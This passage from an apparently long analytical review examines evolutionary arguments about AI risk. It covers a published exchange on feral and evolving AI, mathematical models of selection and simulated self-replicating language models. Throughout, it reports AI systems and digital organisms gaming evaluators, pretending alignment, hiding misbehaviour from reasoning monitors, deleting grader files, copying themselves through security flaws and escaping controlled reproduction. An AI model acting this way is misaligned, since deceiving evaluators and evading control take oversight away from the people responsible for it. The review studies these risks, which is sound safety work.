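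People wrote that market's rules, so Boudry and Friederich could fairly call it domestication. A second market, which fined wrong answers, raised accuracy to 94 percent, as one would expect from their aviation example. Still, the first market shows how a breeder can get an unwanted trait by selecting for something linked to it. That link was easy to foresee, but the worry about advanced AI is that some links will not be.

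### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown if they competed and reproduced without human supervision for many generations. They also agree that this would gravely endanger human societies. Boudry even thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose.

Boudry doubts that feral AI would end the world. He argues that malware and its opponents have fought for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely kill off all their hosts, and that well-behaved AI could help to hunt the feral kind. The record of malware is less reassuring than he suggests, because most computer viruses don't vary, by his and Friederich's own account, although some alter their own code. The comparison with parasites depends on their need for a living host. Software on human-run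 computers has the same need, but machines that ran their own factories would be competitors, and competitors do drive species extinct. Boudry acknowledges that early humans wiped out large animals, but replies that feral AI would face other AI, a more intelligent opponent than a mammoth.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but it would not help people if the plans did not take them into account.

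### The exchange in *PNAS*

The paper on evolvable AI had already criticised the domestication argument, in passages that Boudry quotes. Breeders chose animals for traits such as fur colour and milk taste, which do not affect whether people can control them. Developers choose AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses chess moves. An agent that can write software and use a bank account has many more ways to get round a restriction, so chess programs are weak evidence about such agents.

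Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argued that control of AI is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select models that grab attention or evade filters. Boudry sees this as breeding by many people, some of them malicious, and attributes any resulting harm to human intentions. That may settle who is to blame, but the harm would be the same.

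Boudry condensed his case into a letter to *PNAS*, arguing that the authors overstated how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They began with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They wrote that because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

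In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that forgoing a technology also does harm. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might deserve special treatment. The reply goes further than the declaration, which mentions only cost-effective measures. This difference matters little for the mildest proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because both sides support it. It matters much more for restrictions on who may copy and modify ordinary models, which would impose some burden on many legitimate users.

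The reply also argues that even careful breeding can go wrong, because evaluators can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions potatoes that breeders unintentionally made poisonous. Boudry says that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. That is true, but misjudging a puppy produced only one dangerous dog, while a developer who misjudges a model may have a million copies running within days.

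Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry replies that a language model only imitates deceptive people and has no stake in the outcome, since its own spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. He also expects developers to retrain models that deceive. Retraining works against deception that developers notice, but it could leave better-hidden deception untouched. Such deception could build up by selection only if hidden deceivers spread more than honest models over many generations, and neither side cites evidence that they do.

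Müller and colleagues see signs that the danger is near, citing tests in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this copying isn't yet evolution, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

The last disagreement is over the phrase "Wuhan moment". The April paper asked whether AI was approaching one, and Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a vast history in the wild. The authors now say they meant that the routes by which animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His original objection still has some force, because AI systems have no such history in the wild.

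A second letter, from Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, followed on 10 July and took up the practical problem of telling a breeder scenario from an ecosystem one. They propose that assessors check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- it can start new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
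- something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- rewards, sales, survival or the evasion of controls favour some versions over others;
- it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, rented servers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would record each system's ancestry, as pedigree breeders do, and would release a system only if it met set conditions. The system could not obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised, and every variant would carry a signature that lets the developer revoke it.

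Müller and colleagues had recommended restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh's proposal is the most usable in the exchange because they specify what an inspector would look for. But nearly all their thresholds are yes-or-no rules, so they don't establish how much variation or how many generations to allow. Records and signatures also bind only developers who cooperate. In its summary, the institute asks for central human control of reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which seems unachievable for models that anyone can already download.

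### The substrate-needs argument

The AI safety writers Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen extend the evolutionary argument. They say that even AI systems with good intentions would eventually make Earth unlivable because of what machines are made of. They call this substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is the physical material it runs on.

The argument starts from machines that maintain and replace all their own parts. Such machines work best in different conditions from the ones people need. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and chip factories use heat and gases that would kill a person. The machines affect their surroundings in more ways than any controller can predict. Some parts and designs happen to have side effects that improve conditions for machines. Those parts and designs last longer and become more numerous, so over time the environment drifts towards what machines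 need and away from what life needs. According to Landry and Ellen, giving the system kind goals wouldn't help, because it could never detect and correct all the drift.

One objection is that a controller doesn't have to predict everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather. A capable system with the goal of keeping people alive could measure oxygen, temperature and a list of poisons, and shut down whatever disturbed them. Copying can also be checked far more strictly in software than in biology, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. And protecting machines in a sealed, dry building would take far fewer resources than removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

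Defenders of the argument can answer that the controller is also made of parts that wear out and vary, so selection would favour parts that weaken it. In cancer, for example, cells that escape the body's limits on division multiply at the body's expense. But most human bodies hold cancer off for decades, and some animals do so for a century or more. Landry and Ellen identify a real pressure, but their conclusion requires that it always overcomes control in the end. To show that, they would need rates of drift and correction. Even if they are right, the process might take so long that other dangers would matter first.

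### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions. They disagree about whether people will keep control of AI reproduction and how much protection that control would give.

Human control over how AI systems evolve may be less reassuring about expansion than Boudry and Friederich suppose. They report that people and livestock make up more than 96 percent of the world's mammals by weight. Farmers control cattle breeding almost completely, yet cattle occupy land that wild animals once used. The cattle didn't have to be selfish or escape to spread, because people wanted more of them. AI systems that stayed obedient to their owners could displace other people in much the same way, if the owners kept building data centres and power plants for them.

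Loss of control adds a different danger, because nobody could stop the expansion. The hardest step in the argument made by Hendrycks and by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry is physical expansion. A feral population confined to existing computers could steal processing time and money for years without adding any machines to the world's stock. To take land, it would have to run construction itself or pay people to build for it. Paying people is much easier, and selection could favour it without any variant understanding why, because copies that earned more could rent more servers and so leave more copies. Data-centre companies would then expand to meet the demand, perhaps without knowing who their customers were.

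## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Biologists have described natural selection with equations for about a century, and a few researchers have adapted those equations to AI. The equations make clear which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they cannot show that AI systems will evolve into something dangerous. Some claims that sound obvious hold only under extra assumptions, such as the claim that selection always produces fitter systems.

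### Fisher's theorem

In evolutionary theory, fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves, whatever its other merits. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher argued in 1930 that selection raises a population's average fitness, and raises it faster when individuals differ more. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes this "fundamental theorem" as

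⟨f(t+1)⟩ − ⟨f(t)⟩ = Var(f) / ⟨f(t)⟩,

where ⟨f(t)⟩ is the average fitness in generation t and Var(f) is the variance, a measure of how widely fitness differs between individuals. Variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls.

Suppose half the individuals in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts that the average will rise by 0.5. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since three quarters of the next generation descend from the three-copy type, which makes the new average 2.5. If all individuals are identical, the variance is zero and the average does not change, which is Hintze's point about exact copies of a weight file.

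The theorem holds only if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. If a third of the better type's offspring were faulty and left only one copy each, the average would fall back to 2, cancelling the gain from selection. Mutation can even let a less fit type displace a fitter one, if the less fit type's mutants do nearly as well as their parents and the fitter type's mutants mostly fail. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

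### Descent by design

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can reverse them. An AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything in one step, and its line would be very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a tree that branches forever. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. The amount of program n in the next generation is

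yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

where yₘ is the amount of program m now, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n. People set f but not Q. This is a breeder scenario in which the breeders choose among designs they did not make.

Average fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris admits that this seems odd, since a capable system would be unlikely to design worse ones on purpose. But a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a better design.

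Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation, but B's is eight times as large as A's after five. A test of the present generation measures only immediate fitness, so it would wrongly rank A above B.

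*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a practical case of the same problem. The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, found that an agent's benchmark score did not match its potential for self-improvement, so they instead judge each agent by the performance of all its descendants. This works for coding agents in a laboratory, where a bad generation does little harm, but a safety inspector has to judge a system before seeing how its descendants turn out.

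### What people could predict

Harris proves that fitness rises under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges to the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches, and nearly the whole population ends up close to it. This happens because locked copies of a fit program keep growing at the same rate, so everything less fit falls behind. A weaker condition, under which each program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, only guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

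People who set the fitness function could then predict how well future systems would score, but not necessarily which systems they would be. Harris notes that the population need not settle on any fixed set of programs, and that two competing lines can take turns in the lead forever. Programs with equal scores could still differ in anything the score doesn't measure, such as how much electricity they try to secure. This gives some mathematical support to the claim that later generations change unpredictably, but it shows only that such change is possible. Part of the result also comes from how the model counts programs, because its tree treats even an exact copy as a new program.

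High average fitness does not guarantee safety. If usefulness to people varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded, it converges as fitness converges. But if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even when almost every program is near maximum fitness.

### Selection for deception

Harris also considers evaluators whom an AI system can fool. Fitness is then the sum of two parts,

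f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the evaluators. If the two evolve independently, η-locking holds and fitness is bounded, then selection drives both to their highest reachable values. Suppose two systems are equally capable, and capability earns each of them 8 units of computing power. If deception earns one of them another 2, its line grows 1.25 times as fast and is about nine times as large as the honest line after ten generations (arithmetic).

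The result relies on the assumption that deception does not reduce capability. If each unit gained by deception reduced capability by two units, selection would remove deception. But where deceiving an evaluator is easier than doing the work, the model gives good reason to expect more deception over time, even if nobody intends it.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though he accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. This remains a serious problem. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the automated grader.

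### How real models descend from one another

Harris's tree leaves out recombination, in which a new system inherits from several parents, though this is common among real models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reports that the public repository Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. Most are retrained versions of a few original models, models trained on the originals' output, or mergers that average several models' weights. In his experiments, merged specialists outperformed all their parents. Self-modifying agents can also recombine. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions Group-Evolving Agents, a system that combines agents from different branches of its family tree.

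With recombination, a line that is dying out can still pass a useful component to a successful one, so its lineage exponent no longer determines its influence. Harris's proof of convergence does not cover this case. His finding that fitness need not rise still holds, because systems need not recombine. The argument about deception also broadly holds, since evaluators who reward deception still favour deceptive systems, and a merger could combine one parent's capability with another's ability to deceive people.

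The assumption that descendants resemble their ancestors looks sound for now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that members of a family resemble one another significantly. The archive of earlier agents that *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes is a rough equivalent of locking. However, an archive preserves good designs without guaranteeing them a share of computing power, and companies retire old models.

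Developers have more control today than Harris suggests, because they still choose the training data, methods and goals for most new models and so influence Q as well as f. Their influence on Q will shrink if AI systems take over more of the design work. If systems also obtained their own computing power, people would lose control of f. The equations would still hold, but fitness would then mean success at getting computers, and advice about choosing better tests would be useless.

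### Why helping people might pay

Lo and Zhao model AI systems and people as two populations that affect each other's growth. An instance is one running copy of an AI system. An "aligned" instance spends a share c of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" instance spends everything on making more copies. The inherited trait is how often members of a lineage take the aligned action. "Aligned" describes only behaviour, so an aligned instance need not care about anyone.

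Occasionally a shock hits a whole lineage at once, such as a fault in weights or infrastructure that all its copies share. People then repair some of the instances, and they may prefer those that have helped them. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth a little in normal times but improves its chance of being repaired after a shock. If people always recognise the helpful instances and AI systems cannot repair themselves, a lineage grows fastest when the aligned share of its behaviour is p/c, up to a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shock in each cycle of training and deployment, and c measures how much helping slows growth in normal times.

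With shocks in 2 percent of cycles and a cost of 10 percent, that share is only a fifth. It drops to about 8 percent if people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86 percent (calculated from their formula). Even with perfect judgement, it is zero once AI systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can repair them.

Rewards in normal times work better. If people choose correctly with probability s and give the chosen instances a reward worth a share B of their normal output, fully aligned behaviour wins whenever

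(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

If helpful AI instances can be told apart from self-directed ones with 90 percent accuracy, and helping puts an instance at a 10 percent disadvantage, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough to offset it (arithmetic). The reward must go specifically to the instances that help, because if all AI systems share the wealth that helpful AI creates, self-directed ones gain as much without the disadvantage.

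Growth can destroy the arrangement even if the technology stays the same. Suppose AI systems can initially repair themselves only 2 percent as well as people can repair them. If their number grows tenfold and people's capacity for repairs does not, each instance gets a tenth as much help from people. Self-repair is then 20 percent as effective as human repair, and the AI systems' incentive to help people disappears. If AI systems cannot recover at all without people, they cannot drive the human population to zero in this model, because fewer people means fewer repairs and each shock then does more damage to the AI population. Incomplete closure would protect people in a similar way.

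Even if there is some aligned behaviour, there may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters and found enough aligned behaviour in 2.4 percent of them, or in 36.4 percent when people gave a reward of 20 percent. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a probability. Nobody has good data on how often shocks of this kind occur.

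### What a penalty does

People can also restrict the systems they distrust. In the simplest case, there are no shocks or rewards, and people identify every self-directed instance. Before any losses, each instance leaves m copies in the next cycle. A penalty removes a share π of a self-directed instance's copies, and alignment reduces an aligned instance's copies by a share c. A self-directed instance then leaves m(1−π) copies and an aligned one leaves m(1−c), so aligned instances leave more copies when π exceeds c.

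This condition determines which type's share grows, but not whether the dangerous type declines in number. Suppose m is 3, c is 10 percent and π is 30 percent. Each aligned instance then leaves 2.7 copies and each self-directed one leaves 2.1, so self-directed instances become a smaller share of the total even as their number more than doubles every cycle. The number matters more than the share when the threat depends on how much land and power the machines use.

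If a population of AI systems triples each cycle, control measures must remove more than two thirds of the copies to shrink it. Suppose they remove 80 percent of ordinary copies, whose number then falls by 40 percent each cycle, but only half the copies of a new variant. The variant grows 1.5-fold each cycle, or about 58-fold in ten cycles. Starting with a million ordinary copies and one variant, the total falls for 15 cycles to about 900, which would look like success. It then rises again and passes a million after about 35 cycles. These figures are calculated from assumed rates, not measured in any AI system.

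The example leaves out several factors. A single variant can die out by chance, with a probability of about 24 percent if each of its three copies has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving. The variant also needs free computers to grow, and hiding may slow it down. If it made two copies a cycle instead of three, losing half would keep its numbers constant. Most importantly, the defenders in the example never change their method. If they studied one captured variant and raised its removal rate above two thirds, it would decline as well. The example shows why defenders must measure removal separately for each variant, since one can grow even when the average removal rate is 80 percent.

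### Appearing aligned or escaping

Lo and Zhao then allow for human error and give AI lineages two other ways to respond to a penalty. A lineage can pretend to be aligned while remaining self-directed, or escape by reproducing through channels that people do not control. In their example, alignment reduces the number of copies a lineage leaves by 10 percent, pretending by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the instances that don't pretend or escape. The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, as a share of m.

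| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Aligned instances prevail only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A harsher penalty backfires because it also falls on aligned instances that evaluators misjudge, while pretenders avoid it entirely. Fewer misjudgments would widen this range. If pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would make aligned instances prevail, even if evaluators never misjudged them. Making pretending harder would then do more good than raising the penalty.

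Some evidence supports the pretending response. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This happened during training rather than through competition between lineages, but the incentive was the same.

Aligned behaviour can also persist long enough after control ends to mislead people. In three simulated cases, it averaged at least 87 percent over the first 50 AI generations after control ended, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20 and 48 percent. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach those levels. The decline can be much faster without targeted help or rewards. If fully aligned instances reproduce 5 percent less than self-directed ones in each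 generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls by about 92 percent in 50 generations.

### Training instead of selection

The weakest assumption in the coevolution model is that each instance uses its own resources to make more copies of itself. Today companies decide how many copies of a model to run, mainly according to what customers will pay for, and a copy that neglects its work does not gain more computers. Copies of one AI model also tend to behave alike, whereas the coevolution model lets each act independently. Lo and Zhao find that if all copies act together, selection favours either complete alignment or none, and alignment becomes harder to sustain. The model's precise thresholds therefore have little relevance to current systems. The argument about penalties is more robust because it assumes only that evaluators are imperfect and that systems can fool them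 without using too many resources.

Developers also usually retrain a model that misbehaves instead of waiting for a better one to outnumber it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two processes. Under selection alone, a type that starts as one in a million and leaves 10 percent more offspring than the others needs roughly 140 generations to become common (calculated from these figures). A lineage that learns and passes on what it learned does not have to wait for a rare type to spread. If it closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour each generation, it closes about nine tenths of the original gap in ten generations. Agents that also generate and test several variants of themselves adapt faster still.

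Testing more variants speeds up selection, which helps people only if the evaluator rewards what they want. If it rewards something else, the system reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. A company that scored its systems on factory output and ignored the land they used could therefore get systems that use too much land within a few rounds of training, long before natural selection would have produced them.

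## Experiments with evolving programs and language models

Researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve inside computers since about 1990, and recently one researcher did the same with small language models. Copying and copying errors actually happen in these experiments, so researchers can observe how a population responds to selection instead of assuming it. The results are relevant mainly to how later generations change, and much less to whether evolving systems would expand.

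### Parasites and programs that played dead

An early experiment used Tierra, a simulated computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes how the biologist Thomas Ray started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for processor time, which stood in for energy, and for 60,000 bytes of memory, which stood in for space. Copying sometimes went wrong, so offspring varied. A routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that there would have been no room for new programs without it.

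Ray also designed Tierra so that programs were more likely to keep working after a mutation. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by its pattern instead of its exact address. When a program reaches a jump instruction, Tierra searches the surrounding memory for the nearest matching pattern, and the program continues from there, even if that code belongs to another program.

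This made parasites possible. Some mutants lost the code for copying but kept a jump that led to it. The search then took them to a neighbour's copying code, which they used to reproduce. They were shorter than their hosts, so each copy took less work, but an account of Tierra from the arts festival Ars Electronica notes that they could not replicate alone. Hosts with patterns that no longer matched spread next, followed by parasites that got round this defence and "hyper-parasites" that took processor time from the parasites. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

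Ray planned the copying, the errors and the competition in Tierra, but not the parasites, which took resources from other programs without having goals or intelligence. They could not take anything from outside Tierra because they were only data to the real computer. Ray wanted this separation because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that changed too much for anyone to eradicate, though he also suspected that real machine code was too fragile to evolve far.

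Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created a similar platform, Avida, in 1993. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, Avida gives programs extra processor time for solving computing tasks, such as adding two numbers, so good solvers copy themselves faster. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. Their hardest task was to decide whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. In Lehman and colleagues' account, about half the populations evolved this ability, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several of the successful lines had passed through harmful mutations, two of which halved the programs' fitness. These are examples of the temporary decline that Harris's model allows.

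Ofria ran into a more worrying kind of unpredictability in a study where he tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, which let them pass. When Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, programs evolved that did the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still gain from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the live population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

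This is direct evidence that imperfect controls select for ways to evade them. It also shows that selection can produce something that works like deception in programs that understand nothing. But Ofria's solution worked because he stopped relying on a separate test and measured the trait where it mattered.

Another case involved GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software. The scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and every other one, though they were still broken.

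Lehman and colleagues chose such stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often surprises happen. It also leaves out any surprises that researchers didn't notice.

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote the first program in Tierra by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it back into two. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of runs within 16,000 rounds.

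They first credited this mainly to the way programs modified themselves and one another. A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that spots a single replicator before it spreads, and revised that explanation. The first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs when strings interacted, after 29 million when strings were purely random, and after only 450,000 when strings were random but half their bytes were working instructions. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator could not spread without it.

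Chance produces replicators only when the shortest possible one is very short. In a one-instruction language called SUBLEQ, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular 25-byte string turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random tries (256²⁵), though other strings might work too. Nothing the size of a language model will arise this way, but people have already built language models, so what happens after the first copy matters more. When the researchers planted one working replicator among random strings, replicators took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time, because other programs can overwrite a lone replicator before it spreads.

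### A language model that trains its own offspring

Hintze tested whether a language model could itself be the thing that reproduces and evolves. Each model passes on a string of text, its genome, which has the same double use as the blueprint in von Neumann's machine. One generation goes as follows:

1. A control program, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the genome as a computer program. This writes a training script.
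2. The script builds a new language model with no knowledge and trains it to recite the genome when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the new model this prompt and records the reply.
4. The reply is the genome of the next generation, and the cycle starts again.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even a well-trained model therefore occasionally produces a wrong byte, and these sampling errors are the mutations.

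The simplest working genome had 1,791 bytes and built a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 all failed, because almost any change to the code broke it. One saved its model under a misspelled file name. Ray had tried to design this fragility out of Tierra. To find out whether mutations could be inherited, Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring carried the error.

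### How exact copying evolved

The share of a replicator's offspring that are exact copies is its copy fidelity. If each of a genome's L bytes comes out wrong with an independent probability e, then

copy fidelity = (1 − e)^L.

Long genomes therefore need very low error rates. To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator with a genome of 2,750 bytes and a fidelity of 5.5 percent, which by this formula means it miscopied about one byte in 950. Its genome included 48 short lines of arithmetic that together set the model's size and how it trained. An error in one of these lines changed the model slightly instead of destroying it.

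Each of the 100 models in the population received 40 trillion arithmetic operations of computing per generation. Training used part of this, and each offspring took another trillion. The first model used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the models' offspring and drew the next 100 at random. No other score affected selection, so a model could gain an advantage only by copying more accurately or training with less computing.

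In the early generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. After 16 generations, fidelity averaged 92 percent, or about one wrong byte in 33,000 by the same formula. Two mutations explain most of the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 settings. The first made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn 2.5 times as fast. All 88 models that could reproduce at the end had inherited both.

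This result comes from one population, and Hintze had provided settings that mutations could easily alter. It still shows that selection acting on a language model's own errors can improve the model's copying, without a programmer choosing the improvements.

An earlier population started from the same poor replicator but under a different rule, in which the box selected parents only by how few resources their training used. In generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed its settings, and so hardly trained at all, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. It could not produce working offspring, and the population died out in the next generation. The breeder's selection rule was a mistake, like the faulty scoring in GenProg. In an ecosystem scenario, a sterile mutant would simply have left no descendants.

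### What happens to traits that nobody selects

Drift is change in inherited traits that selection neither favours nor removes. To measure it, Hintze followed three single lineages over hundreds of generations. Each lineage carried different extra material in its genome. At each step, the box compared a few offspring, continued with the best and dropped the parent.

The first carried a short story that the models copied but never used. Selection favoured accurate copying that took little computation, and the number of operations per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. This selection made the models simpler rather than more capable. Part of the reduction came from losing attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one part of a text to another, which a model doesn't need if it only recites one string.

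Meanwhile the story decayed. It lost its title, words such as "answer" became "answe", and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. Two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Drift was only part of the cause, because each later copy of a shorter story took fewer resources to make, so selection favored the deletions.

The second lineage gives a cleaner measurement. It carried 100 questions with answers, and the first model answered all of them correctly, but knowing the answers brought no advantage. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the 100 lines, and the models answered only 84 questions correctly. That rate implies that half the lines would be altered after about 700 steps.

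In the third lineage, selection was based on performance at a task. The genome contained 64 letters that controlled a simple agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The training script deliberately varied only these letters. The agent initially got 47.5 percent of trials right, about the same as chance, and reached 100 percent after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Parts of the replicator that were not under selection still drifted. An early mutation doubled the resources needed for copying, and a later one damaged the code that varied the letters, so it could no longer produce three of the 12 kinds of letter it used.

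These results bear on whether safe behaviour would persist. Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and its descendants reproduce with errors. If refusing doesn't affect how many descendants a system leaves, the behaviour should gradually decay, as the answers did. If refusing loses a system customers or computing power, selection would remove the behaviour faster than drift would.

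The comparison may fail because each fact in Hintze's genomes occupied its own line, so a mutation could damage it without affecting anything else. In a large model, safe behaviour might be bound up with abilities that selection preserves. Lehman and colleagues describe a digital experiment in which some populations kept producing a substance that helped their neighbours, even after making it became a disadvantage. The genes for the substance overlapped with genes essential for survival, so most mutations that removed them also damaged the essential genes. Developers might similarly protect safe behaviour by making it hard to remove without losing useful skills. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a large language model, and Hintze's experiments do not test it.

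Drift also depends on the number of generations. A commercial model family retrained once a year would take 700 years to go through 700 generations, while a population retrained daily would take about two. Large models might drift much faster or more slowly per generation than Hintze's did.

### Populations that stopped evolving

Hintze's models retrained their offspring from scratch, which is slow and expensive. A real model that escaped would more likely copy its weight file. Tests of existing models have examined this kind of copying. An exact copy introduces no errors, so in another experiment Hintze let the copying program add some.

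Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a short program that copied them, changing each weight with a small probability. Hintze tried four probabilities, from one in 10,000 to three in a million. These figures imply that a copy differed from its parent in about one weight on average at the highest probability, and that about one copy in 30 had any changes at the lowest. At each probability, he ran 100 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations, selecting models by their performance on the block-catching task.

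The working models adapted only slightly, improving from a starting score of 50 percent to an average of 57 to 60 percent. Most of the text that the weights produced was the copying program rather than the controller for the task, so mutations that had any effect usually broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, this damage built up faster than selection could remove it, and most populations died out.

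Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly every working model, the line that altered the weights had gained a symbol that made the computer ignore the rest of the line, so every child was identical to its parent. These models had an advantage because none of their offspring died from a new mutation. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which identical copies had a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations died out.

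Earlier experiments had similar results. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used digital organisms to compare the mutation rates that selection produced with those that gave the fastest adaptation, and found that selection did not produce the best rate for the long term. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so a lineage with fewer of them does better now, even if it will need them later. Software can copy a file perfectly, which living things cannot do with their DNA.

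These results weaken the claim that escaped AI systems must evolve. Even if some process introduced errors into copies of a weight file, selection could well favour the copies that suppressed that process.

These experiments do not show that escaped AI systems would stay the same. Hintze's frozen populations lived in an unchanging world where nobody was trying to delete them. If defenders removed every identical copy, only a variant could survive. His mutations were also random, whereas an AI agent could deliberately rewrite its own instructions or retrain a copy, and people could modify stolen models. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a body of text, which it would pass on with changes. That would combine easy copying with inherited change, but he did not test it.

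### What it costs to teach a real model's offspring

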